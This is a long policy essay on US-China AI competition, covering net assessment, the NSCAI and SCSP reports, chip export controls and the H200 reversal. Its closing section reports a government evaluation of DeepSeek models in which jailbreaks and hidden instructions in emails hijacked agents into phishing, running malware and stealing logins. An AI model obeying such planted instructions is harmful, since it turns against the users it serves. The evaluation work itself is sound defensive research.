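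AI may be harder to observe than Soviet missiles in some ways, but it is easier in others. A missile silo takes a long time to dig and stays where it is. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article says software may be harder to verify than traditional weapons, and cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that a state could fake an advance fairly easily and send its rivals chasing something unachievable. But anyone can try an AI system that a company sells, whereas American analysts could not test a Soviet missile themselves. Companies also say far more about their work than the Soviet general staff did, though they want to impress customers and investors.

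Satellites corrected the mistaken belief in a missile gap after about four years. For a technology that changes within months, a correction that slow would arrive after governments had acted on the mistake. But analysts can also check forecasts about next year's systems soon after making them, track their accuracy and learn from the results. By contrast, the CIA's detailed review of its own forecasts of Soviet strategic forces did not come until 1989.

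The old reasoning about "requirements" was unreliable even for the Soviet Union, where one leadership decided how many missiles to buy, and it is less reliable still when companies build the technology. A company developing AI responds to customers and domestic competitors as well as to its government, so its plans are a poor guide to the state's intentions, and it may not build what the state plans.

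The record also doesn't supply a rule for discounting warnings about China. Someone who had learned from the missile gap to halve every forecast would have done badly in 1964. A decision can also be right even when the forecast behind it is wrong. The Bulletin article cites the American race to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany as a mistaken sprint, because Hitler had decided against a major effort in 1942. But it accepts that the scientists who started the race were right to do so given what they knew.

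The record cannot test whether these habits hide dangers that no enemy intends, because the estimates were about what Moscow would build and do and did not cover accidents with nuclear weapons. The closest example of a shared danger is one that the estimators missed. In 1980, both sides of the argument over the American estimate expected Soviet power to peak in the early to mid-1980s. In 1981, Soviet intelligence began an unprecedented alert against a surprise nuclear attack by the United States and NATO. The alert was most intense in late 1983.

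## Net assessments of American and Chinese AI

American net assessors could count Soviet missile launchers, but they had nothing comparable to count when they began to study AI. A trained model is a file, and how much a country benefits from it depends on chips, engineers and the organizations that use it. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment took up the subject in a summer study in 2016, six years before the release of ChatGPT. James Baker was running the office by then, after Andrew Marshall's retirement.

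The office kept most of its work secret, but two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) drew on the 2016 study for a public paper. Baker commented on a draft, and one of the researchers held a fellowship named after Marshall.

### AI as a change in the sources of power

Daniels and Chang (2021), in *National Power After AI*, began by criticizing how most analysts compared the two countries. These analysts asked how much AI would improve what each side already had, for example by making aircraft 10 percent faster, and concluded that whoever adopted the most AI soonest would win. Daniels and Chang thought this misled American strategists because it left out the new vulnerabilities, costs and accident risks that come with adopting AI. It also assumed that the contest itself would stay the same, when AI might change both how states acquire power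 and what they want it for.

They also doubted that anyone could build a universal measure of national power. Scholars have proposed dozens, which tend to do badly outside the cases that inspired them. Marshall gave the example of Japan, which in 1938 had about half the population of the United States and a tenth of its national product, yet built a navy that could challenge the American one.

In place of a single measure, Daniels and Chang described three effects of a major invention:

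- It adds new elements of power, as the internal combustion engine did with oil. For AI they named data, skilled people, computing power and organizations able to use the technology.
- It changes how much the old elements matter. They called these weights "coefficients". Modern navies made oceans a weaker shield against attack, and AI that feeds on personal data might favor authoritarian states that already collect it.
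- It changes states' intermediate goals. Before the Industrial Revolution, conquering land was one of the main ways to get richer. Afterward a state could also build factories.

Daniels and Chang counted the ability to manage AI safety and security among the new elements of national power, because a system that an army relies on but cannot interpret may fail in the field. They quoted the computer scientist Michael Jordan, who compared large AI systems to bridges built before civil engineering existed, some of which fell down. They wanted special investment in testing and warned that an enemy could corrupt the data a system learns from.

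Two authors working in Marshall's tradition raised accident risk in their opening paragraphs as a reason to distrust the picture of a race, which is evidence that net assessors can see a risk from the technology. But their stated purpose was to help the United States in a long competition with authoritarian governments such as China's. For that purpose, an American accident would count as an American weakness and a Chinese accident as an American opportunity. The method is less suited to assessing a failure in one country that harms both.

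### What became of the office

On February 7, 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask whether the Office of Net Assessment was still necessary. According to Breaking Defense (2025), Grassley suspected financial waste and requested information on the net assessments the office had produced since 2007, along with a decade of its contracts. On March 13, Hegseth ordered the office disbanded. Bertuca (2025) reported in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment* that Hegseth meant to rebuild it. The Pentagon's chief spokesman said the new version would be "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities".

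The office was small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, but it had influential defenders. The think tank CNAS (2025) credited the office's analysts with an early warning about China. After the Cold War, most of Washington expected China to become a responsible member of the international order as its economy opened. The office's analysts studied the Chinese leadership and concluded that it wanted the means to overturn that order. CNAS considers this the office's great success, although it was a judgment about intent, the kind that analysts were supposed to avoid under the capabilities rule.

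*Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* (2025), a commentary from the Singapore research school RSIS, predicted that closing the office would turn the Pentagon toward short-term priorities and raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation. On this view, a long, careful comparison of two rivals makes war between them less likely because each is less prone to misjudge the other.

The office seems to have survived in a reduced form. The Washington Post reported on October 24, 2025, that Hegseth had restored and downgraded it, and the encyclopedia article *Office of Net Assessment* adds that its budget was smaller. But the Department of Defense's official list of key officials (2026), current to June 2026, records that Hegseth abolished both the office and the director's post in March 2025, and does not mention a restoration. The department still placed net assessment among its former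 and disestablished positions in the August edition. Both accounts could be right if a smaller staff now works without a director who personally advises the secretary, since the list tracks that post.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Well before the order to close the office, other bodies had begun to make such comparisons in public. Congress created the most prominent of them, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. It asked the commission how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defense needs. It also directed the commission to study American competitiveness, foreign progress, and the risks of both American and foreign advances in military AI, including escalation. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the fifteen-member commission, and Robert Work, a former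 deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair.

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its *Final Report* in March 2021. The report broke AI down into talent, data, hardware, algorithms, applications, and the ability to integrate them. The commissioners judged that China was already a peer in some areas of research and ahead in some applications, and that it could overtake the United States as the leading AI power within a decade. They were especially worried about hardware, because American companies relied on factories in Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland, for their most advanced chips.

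Their main recommendations followed from that comparison. They wanted the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025, and federal spending on non-defense AI research to double each year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. They also wanted the United States to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. A new Technology Competition Council in the White House, chaired by the vice president, would direct the effort.

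The commissioners also addressed accidents and unreliable systems. In one of the report's sixteen chapters, on autonomous weapons and the dangers of AI in warfare, they considered how automated forces might escalate a crisis faster than people could control it. They recommended that the United States publicly affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons, seek the same commitment from China and Russia, and discuss crisis stability with both. In another chapter, on what they called "justified confidence" in AI systems, they urged more research on making AI robust, better testing methods, and the appointment of officials to ensure that departments used them.

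They argued for reliability largely because adoption depended on it. If AI systems behaved unpredictably, commanders would refuse to use them, Congress would stop paying for them, and the country would fall behind. On this reasoning, safety and speed support each other. They often do, since a tank crew will not switch on a targeting system that mistakes trucks for tanks. But they conflict when a system works well enough to be attractive and testing it properly would take another two years, because a 2025 deadline creates pressure to field it anyway.

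The commissioners also compared the United States with its rivals when they discussed unsafe weapons. They believed that existing American procedures could ensure that autonomous weapons were safe and lawful, and they saw little evidence that rivals had equally rigorous procedures. That may well have been true. They opposed a global ban on such weapons partly because they doubted that China and Russia would comply. The report makes practical proposals for addressing the risk from the technology, but these passages treat that risk partly as another difference between the two sides.

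### The SCSP scorecard

After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private group that continued much of its work. In January 2025 SCSP published *Welcome to the Arena*, which compared the two countries in twelve areas of technology for the incoming administration. *Welcome to the Arena* had five stated purposes, one of which was to show what a Technology Competition Council would produce if the government created one, as the commission had proposed four years earlier.

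The scorecard is net assessment in a compressed form. For each technology the analysts give a verdict on who leads and a second verdict on the direction of the trend, and they state their confidence in each one separately. They also list "wildcards", events that might upset the forecast. The entry for advanced batteries shows how this works:

| Question | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads now? | China | High |
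| Which way is the trend going? | Contested | Low |

The confidence ratings improve on many Cold War estimates because they separate what analysts can count today from what they expect. Current battery manufacturing capacity, for example, is easy to count. In 2023 China could make 1,705 gigawatt-hours of batteries a year and the United States 93. But capacity counts can mislead, as counts of what Soviet missile factories could produce once did. SCSP notes among its wildcards that Chinese manufacturers used less than 40% of their maximum output that year. The verdict still holds, because 40% of 1,705 is about 680 gigawatt-hours, more than seven times what all American plants could have made.

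SCSP found that the United States led in AI and that China was closing the gap, helped by centralized funding and a focus on commercialization. The analysts based their judgments on numbers and expert opinion about "actual fielded capabilities", and used measures such as trends in scientific publications only as indirect evidence. This preference is sensible because a paper can present an idea that nobody has yet made work.

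The scorecard's two main questions are which country leads and which way the trend is going, and neither covers risk from the technology itself. An accident that could happen in either country changes neither answer, however likely it is, unless it slows one side more than the other. If both countries doubled the power of their AI systems in a year and learned nothing about controlling them, the scorecard would show no change. An analyst could mention the danger among the wildcards, where SCSP put Chinese overcapacity in batteries, but wildcards get no verdict or confidence rating, so nobody has to track them from one edition to the next.

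The scorecard could easily include a third row on whether each country's ability to test and control its AI systems was keeping pace with what those systems could do, and the answer could be "no" for both. SCSP left this out because it designed the scorecard to answer a different question, which it stated openly.

SCSP also tried to measure the priorities of nations and organizations, which is more unusual. Its researchers gathered lists of priority technologies published by governments, companies, investors and others, 78 in 2022 and 112 more by the time of the new report. They counted how often each technology appeared and proposed the counts as a proxy for those priorities. In American lists, AI applications rose from 12% of the technologies mentioned in 2022 to 22% in 2024. But the researchers included anything labeled AI, autonomous or "smart" in that category, so smart traffic lights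 and a machine able to do scientific research would count equally.

### The proposal for a Manhattan Project

The difference between those two ambitions became important in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the twelve-member commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The commission's top recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The commission used a stricter definition, under which AGI must be as good as or better than people in every cognitive domain.

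They proposed long-term government contracts for leading AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the Pentagon to give AI supplies its top "DX" priority rating, which obliges manufacturers to fill those orders ahead of others.

The case for such a project depends heavily on what China is trying to do. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI, but the recommendation cited no Chinese program to build it. Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners described Beijing's support for AI and other technologies. That support is good evidence that the Chinese government wants to lead in AI, but weak evidence that it is running a crash program to build AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this objection within days, in *China Hawks Are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024).

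A supporter could answer that if AGI would give its owner a decisive advantage, the United States should build it first whatever Beijing intends, so the evidence hardly matters. Like every worst-case argument, this one is weak when the precaution can provoke the rival.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the missing estimate. Suppose that without an American project there is a 20% chance that China starts a crash program, and that the United States would lose the resulting race half the time. The chance of losing is then 10%. Now suppose that an American project cuts the chance of losing a race to 20%, but that China, seeing the project, becomes 70% likely to start its own. The overall chance of losing rises to 70% × 20%, or 14%, because the greater likelihood of a race outweighs the better American odds of winning it.

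If China was already likely to race, the result reverses. At a starting probability of 60%, the chance of losing is 30% without the project and less than half that with it. The break-even point with these figures is 28%. A commission that recommends the project is in effect claiming that the probability that China would race anyway is above some such threshold, and this was the claim that most needed evidence. The calculation also leaves out accidents that two hurried programs might cause, and including them would raise the threshold.

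### A rival with a different goal

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese industrial policy, testified in 2026 that Chinese policymakers mainly want useful AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and offices, and are not organizing their effort around a race to AGI.

Official Chinese targets fit his description. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which called for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. These are targets for use, so a country could meet them with models some way behind the best.

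Other evidence suggests that some Chinese companies and parts of the Chinese state are pursuing AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said the same of his company in February 2025. Researchers at CSET have argued that parts of the Chinese state are looking for their own route to AGI. In *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), Hannas, Chang and Chou described a program in that city to develop AI through contact with the physical world, and presented it as an alternative path to AGI.

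In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior decision-making body, called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Translators often render this as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists, so the term alone does not show which the Politburo meant.

Much of this evidence is compatible with Chan's account, because he was describing policymakers, and a company can have more ambitious plans than its government. A harder objection is that China's goal may be modest because its means are limited. American chip controls limit how large a frontier program China could run. A government that cannot get enough chips for a race has good reason to say that it prefers to use AI in factories, and it might change its mind if it could get them. Daniels and Chang's third effect also applies here, since a breakthrough could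 make AGI look more valuable to Beijing.

An example with two imaginary countries can help show whether a scorecard could detect that two sides want different things. Each country gets one score out of 10 for the quality of its best models and another for how widely its economy uses AI.

| | Best models | Use across the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Country X | 9 | 5 |
| Country Y | 7 | 7 |

If an analyst gives the two columns equal weight, the countries tie at 7. If the best models get 80% of the weight, X leads by 8.2 to 7, and if they get 20%, Y leads by 7 to 5.8. The choice of weight depends on what the analyst thinks the competition is for, so X and Y could each conclude from the same table that it was winning by its own standard.

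An overall verdict hides this, and so does a trend line. If Y's best models improve from 7 to 8, an analyst in X will report that the gap is narrowing and may conclude that Y is racing to catch up, when Y wanted better models for its factories. American estimators made a similar error in the 1950s when they assumed that the Soviet air force, like their own, was planning for intercontinental war.

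A more detailed scorecard can suggest that the two countries have different strengths, and possibly different aims. SCSP, for example, found that the United States leads in innovation while China excels at commercialization in several sectors. An analyst could test this by looking at how China divides its resources rather than at how much it has. Relevant questions include whether the state puts its scarce chips into one enormous training run or spreads them among hundreds of firms, and whether it rewards local officials for adoption or for breakthroughs. Marshall and Loftus worked this way when they noticed how much the Soviet Union spent on air defense. They were looking for a weakness to exploit, but the same attention to choices can reveal that a rival is pursuing a different goal from the one analysts had assumed.

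A country's AI investments don't reveal its goal with certainty. A country that builds data centers for its hospitals can later use some of them to train a frontier model, so a hospital program and a frontier program may look alike in their early stages. Analysts who focus on capabilities are right to point this out. To address the problem, analysts can state which goal they are assuming and what evidence would change that assumption, which they could do in one more line of a scorecard.

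### Companies, funders and the race story

Another explanation for the focus on China is that technology companies and wealthy funders promoted the story of an AI race, and analysts picked it up from them. The companies want government contracts, cheap electricity and light regulation, and a dangerous foreign rival gives the government a good reason to provide all three. This explanation does not depend on how analysts assess threats.

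Companies have cited competition with China when arguing for policies that benefit them. When Mark Zuckerberg appeared before the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of his notes, which included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to protect its right to train models on copyrighted material, warning that the AI race would be effectively over if Chinese developers could use such data freely and American developers could not. Both companies would have had an interest in these outcomes even without Chinese competition.

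People with financial interests in AI also helped write the comparisons. Besides Schmidt, the National Security Commission on AI included Safra Catz, the chief executive of Oracle; Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business; and senior researchers from Microsoft and Google. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, but it found no indication that he had broken ethics rules. After his time on the commission, Schmidt founded SCSP, which continued to advocate the council the commission had proposed. Helberg was an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defense software company, while serving on the panel that called for a Manhattan Project.

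These conflicts of interest don't show that the comparisons were wrong. Congress wanted people who understood AI, and in 2018 most such people worked for companies or had shares in one. SCSP's battery figures would be just as lopsided if someone with no financial interest had compiled them. The conflict of interest matters most where evidence is thin and analysts have to rely on judgment, as with China's aims.

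The timing is a bigger problem for this explanation. If CNAS is right about the Office of Net Assessment, government analysts were focusing on China long before there was an AI industry to lobby them. The office began studying AI in 2016, two years before Zuckerberg's notes. Company lobbying could have amplified an existing concern with China and attached particular requests to it.

The interested parties also favor different policies. Chipmakers that sell to China have argued for more trade with it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, opposed a Manhattan Project for AGI on the grounds that it would provoke Beijing. Some of the largest philanthropic funding in the field has come from people worried about the technology. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made risks from advanced AI one of its main causes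 and gave $55 million to start CSET, where Daniels and Chang wrote their warning about accidents. Critics accuse the foundation of also buying influence, to make Washington more afraid of AI.

A fair test would be to give the same evidence about Chinese AI to analysts with and without industry funding and see whether their conclusions differed. Even a clear difference would not explain why arguments about beating China appeal to defense audiences. Lobbyists choose arguments they expect to work, and a company that asks a defense committee for lighter rules in the name of beating China is relying on an audience that already thinks in terms of a Red side and a Blue side.

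## The export controls on AI chips

According to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), the American company Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023. The US government could therefore restrict most of China's supply. On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses sensitive exports, issued a rule requiring a license to sell China the most powerful AI chips, the computers that contain them and some of the equipment for making them. Officials would review most applications to sell chips with a "presumption of denial", meaning they would refuse unless the exporter persuaded them otherwise.

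### Denying the capability to every buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security explained its reasoning in the text of the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The reasoning starts from the fact that advanced chips have both civilian and military uses. A chip that helps a hospital read scans can also help a laboratory design a warhead. The bureau wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military planning, improve its calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and monitor its own citizens.

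Officials also wrote that military-civil fusion weakened older American controls by making it harder to tell which items were for restricted uses. Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing the barriers that separate its civilian research and companies from its armed forces and defense industry. The older controls generally applied only when the seller knew that an item was going to a forbidden use. A seller can check a buyer's address and ask what the chips are for, but if a cloud company in Shanghai buys them for online shopping and lends computing time to a missile institute a year later, the seller will probably never hear of it.

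If nobody can verify how a chip is used, the remaining option is to control its sale. An application to sell chips to a Chinese hospital therefore faces the same presumption of denial as an application to sell them to a weapons laboratory.

The rule writes capabilities-based assessment into law. In Singer's terms, it sets each buyer's intent at 1. Officials did consider the intent of the Chinese state, citing China's "demonstrated intent and ability" to use the chips in ways that threatened the United States. They had some evidence for this, including the bureau's 2015 finding that linked four Chinese organizations to supercomputers believed to support nuclear explosive work. But they assumed the connection between the state and the ordinary buyer. Military-civil fusion makes it hard to observe how often civilian chips end up in military hands.

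### Where the line falls

License officers need numerical criteria to apply. The 2022 rule set two thresholds and restricted only chips that met both.

One threshold was a processing score of 4,800 or more. The score is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. The other threshold was the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Developers train large models on thousands of chips that have to keep passing results to one another, so a fast chip with slow connections is less useful for training.

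The controls restricted Nvidia's A100, which exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to Euronews (2022). Nvidia said the new chip met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could reprogram it to exceed the limit. It later offered a newer chip, the H800, that also stayed within the limit. According to Fortune (2023), Nvidia made both chips specifically for the Chinese market.

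Officials responded a year later with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), after learning that chips below the old limit could train AI models nearly as well as those above it. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced that they were dropping the data-exchange test. The new rules restricted any data center chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more. They also covered chips scoring as little as 1,600 if their "performance density", roughly the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was 5.92 or more.

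The density test prevents chipmakers from evading the controls by splitting a chip into smaller ones. Suppose a chip scores 4,800 and has an area of 800 square millimeters. A designer could divide it into three chips that score 1,600 each, and a buyer could order three times as many. Each small chip would pass a test based on the score alone. But its density is 1,600 divided by 267 square millimeters, or about 6, the same as the original's, so the rule still covers it. Officials told reporters that the test would cover the A800 and H800, according to Export Compliance Daily. Exporters of chips just below the thresholds had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a license.

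Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fall below the new limit, as Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China* explains. The H20 was slower at calculation but could read its memory quickly, which helps a company run a finished model for millions of users. Neither version of the rule covered memory speed. Both times, officials measured the capability that seemed most important, and Nvidia built a chip that was strong in another.

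### "As large of a lead as possible"

Three weeks before the first rule, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, explained the reasoning behind it at a summit held by SCSP, the group that later published the technology scorecard. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale" and tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in chips and other foundational technologies. Only the year before, the National Security Commission on AI had asked for a lead of at least two generations in chipmaking.

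The old policy let China's imports improve as American chips improved. Suppose the best American chip scores 5,000 and each new generation, two years apart, doubles the score. Under a rule that keeps China two generations behind, it can always buy chips a quarter as powerful as the best. Under a fixed limit of 4,800, it can at first buy chips almost as good as the best, but after six years the best chip scores 40,000 and the limit is 12% of that. With these figures, the fixed limit is more generous than the two-generation rule for nearly four years, then increasingly strict by comparison.

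Sullivan's formula also has no point at which the lead is large enough. An analyst can check whether the United States has met a goal of being two generations ahead, but if the goal is the largest possible lead, any Chinese progress counts as a shortfall, including progress in hospital software. Sullivan justified this goal by saying that the United States faced a competitor determined to overtake it and willing to spend almost without limit. He also cited the sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced its army to use chips from dishwashers, as evidence that export controls could wear down an adversary's forces as well as protect an American advantage.

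### Objections and the evidence so far

A rival that hears this has reason to feel less safe, which is the security dilemma again. Defenders of the controls can reply that refusing to sell a chip doesn't threaten anyone the way a new bomber does, and that China was building up its forces anyway. The second claim is well supported. The 2022 rule quotes an American intelligence forecast from April 2021, eighteen months before the controls, that China would at least double its nuclear stockpile within a decade.

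The reply is weaker on chips. Chan testified that the 2022 and 2023 controls, together with earlier measures against Huawei, sent "shockwaves" through the Chinese system and made self-sufficiency in chips a priority. China's latest Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through the controls. China had wanted its own chip industry for decades and in 2014 set a goal of leading the world in chips by 2030, so the controls sped up an existing program.

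American sellers' most common objection is that the controls are creating competition for them. In 2025, Chinese companies made 41% of the AI chips sold in China. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a forecast that this share will reach 50% in 2026.

Those percentages overstate the change, because a ban raises the domestic share even if domestic factories don't increase production. If Chinese buyers get 10 chips from local makers and 90 from abroad, the local share is 10%. If the foreign supply then falls to 15, the local share rises to 40%, even though local makers still supply only 10 chips. Output figures are better evidence, and they are rising too. Huawei was expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and its competitor Cambricon planned 500,000. But Chan thinks each Chinese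 chip will remain well behind Nvidia's best for the foreseeable future. Chinese factories cannot buy the most advanced machines for printing circuits, and the older machines they use waste more chips and raise costs. He concludes that the controls slow China's AI in the near term and may speed up its chipmaking in the longer term.

Smuggling is the other common objection. The hearing at which Chan testified, in April 2026, was largely about it. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen, 2026) reported that the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, cited a $2.5 billion smuggling case announced the month before, which he said would be the largest export control violation in American history. Chinese companies can also rent computing time in other countries without moving any chips. Imperfect controls can still partly work, since smuggled chips cost more and it is hard to fill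 a giant data center with them. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

Chan nonetheless estimated that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by as little as several months, and not all of that gap is due to the controls. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, so Chinese companies would have had far fewer chips even without the controls. The controls have probably slowed China, but nobody can say by how many months.

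### The H20 and H200 as a test

The United States tightened its limits on chip sales for a while, then loosened them. If judging rivals by their capabilities controlled American policy, the limits should have stayed in place or tightened for as long as the chips had military uses. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20. In July it reversed that decision, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, then Nvidia's second-best AI chip, in return for a payment to the government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026).

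The change became a formal rule in January 2026. Officials would now judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of denying them by default. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States, a 25% tariff and a cap on shipments to China at half the number going to American customers. The administration had replaced a ban with a ratio, returning to something like the sliding scale that Sullivan had abandoned. By late 2026 Nvidia's newest chips were two generations ahead of the H200.

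Many security analysts wanted to keep the limits tight. David Feith of the Hudson Institute complained that the administration's AI plan of July 2025 had called for denying advanced computing to adversaries, but that the chip decisions had left the policy less clear. At the April hearing, Dmitri Alperovitch, who runs another think tank, called computing power the most important input to winning the AI race. But Chan wanted controls to be selective, and Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* describes a debate moving toward a clearer sliding scale.

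The White House heard this advice and loosened the rules anyway. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied for the sales for months, and Trump announced the H200 decision after meeting the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. This may fit Yarhi-Milo's finding that leaders give great weight to personal meetings while intelligence organizations rely on counts of weapons, but the lobbying could explain the decision just as well. Either way, the analysts' habit has a clearer effect on their advice than on presidents' decisions.

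Supporters of the sales also thought in terms of beating China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to build its own. A net assessor might agree, since a rival's dependence is a lasting advantage. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the online publication Transformer, concludes that the idea of a race outlasted the change of government but was then used to support the opposite policy. The reversal suggests that analysts' habits of thought don't dictate decisions, though both sides remained focused on China.

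China then did much of the restricting itself. On February 24, 2026, an American enforcement official testified that Nvidia had sold no H200s there, as Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026) reported. In July, more Chinese buyers had licenses but deliveries were still negligible, according to Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Beijing was limiting imports to push its companies toward domestic chips. By November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. This counts against the argument that sales would keep China dependent. It also suggests that lifting the controls no longer reverses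 China's drive for self-reliance, which the controls helped speed up.

Late in 2026, the January rule still allows Nvidia to sell China licensed chips of the H200's generation, but the administration never agreed to let it sell the more advanced Blackwell chips. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter that ended on October 25, roughly the value of the smuggling case. On November 17 it said it was no longer shipping them and gave no reason. On November 16, three days before Trump was due to meet Xi again, the administration moved to limit exports to foreign data centers that plan to give Chinese companies remote access, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. China's commerce ministry responded by promising unspecified countermeasures, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips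 to China* (2026).

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

These rules do not restrict what an American company does with its chips unless it sends something abroad, so they would not stop it from training a system that nobody knows how to control. When officials tightened the rule in 2023, they listed dangers such as unmanned combat systems, missile guidance and cyber attacks, all of which involve a rival acting deliberately.

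Some of the people behind the controls were also thinking about the technology itself. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, cites a WIRED report that traces the key work to a small group of officials, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI. The controls may indirectly reduce the risk of an accident, since a dangerous system could escape from fewer places if fewer laboratories had enormous computing power.

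A more ambitious argument for the controls is that a lead over China gives American companies time for safety work. Suppose a new American system needs six months of extra testing before anyone can trust it. If Chinese developers are a year behind, the American company can finish the tests and still release first. If they are three months behind, it has to choose between skipping half the tests and letting them overtake it. On this view, chip controls are a safety measure because they widen the gap, which lets American companies test for longer without losing their lead.

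The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the company's only competitor is in China. If another American company is two months behind, the first can spend only two months testing before a rival overtakes it, however far behind the Chinese companies are. Export controls don't change that, but rules that applied to every American developer could give them all more time to test by making them wait together.

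Using the lead over China for testing also requires a government that is willing to let the lead shrink. A government that wants the largest possible lead will count six months of testing as six months lost. Some analysts who favor the controls would use the time differently. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025), then at a national security research center, wanted export controls along with rapid adoption of AI across the country, free of "undue regulation that exaggerates AI's risks".

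Even if American companies use their lead well, a Chinese laboratory will sooner or later build a similar system, so the lead only postpones the danger. The extra months make the Chinese system safer only if American researchers have learned how to control such a system by then and Chinese engineers use what they learned, which takes some cooperation between the two countries. At an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, one Chinese participant pointed out that the new American AI plan opened with a declaration of a race for global dominance, and said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules.

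## American evaluations of Chinese AI models

The export controls limit what a Chinese company can use to build an AI model, but American officials still have to assess the finished model. This became urgent in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through hard problems step by step. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), R1 cost less than similar American models and upset stock markets around the world. It was also an open-weight model, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers.

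In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China published *DeepSeek Unmasked*, which treated DeepSeek as a tool of the Chinese state. The committee accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, altering its answers to suit the Communist Party, copying American models and using Nvidia chips covered by export controls. These charges concern the company and the Chinese government, and an investigator could have made most of them without running the model. In September a government laboratory reported results from running it.

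### The first government test

In his AI Action Plan of July 2025, President Trump told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, to evaluate leading Chinese models. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarizes the first result. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule). The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them and solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks. One American model also did similar work for 35% less money.

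CAISI then tested how easily an outsider could misuse the models. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to make a model ignore its safety training. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Hijacking uses instructions hidden in the material an agent processes to divert it from the user's task. For example, a user asks an agent to sort her email, one message contains an attacker's instruction to forward her passwords, and a vulnerable agent follows it. In a simulated office, agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

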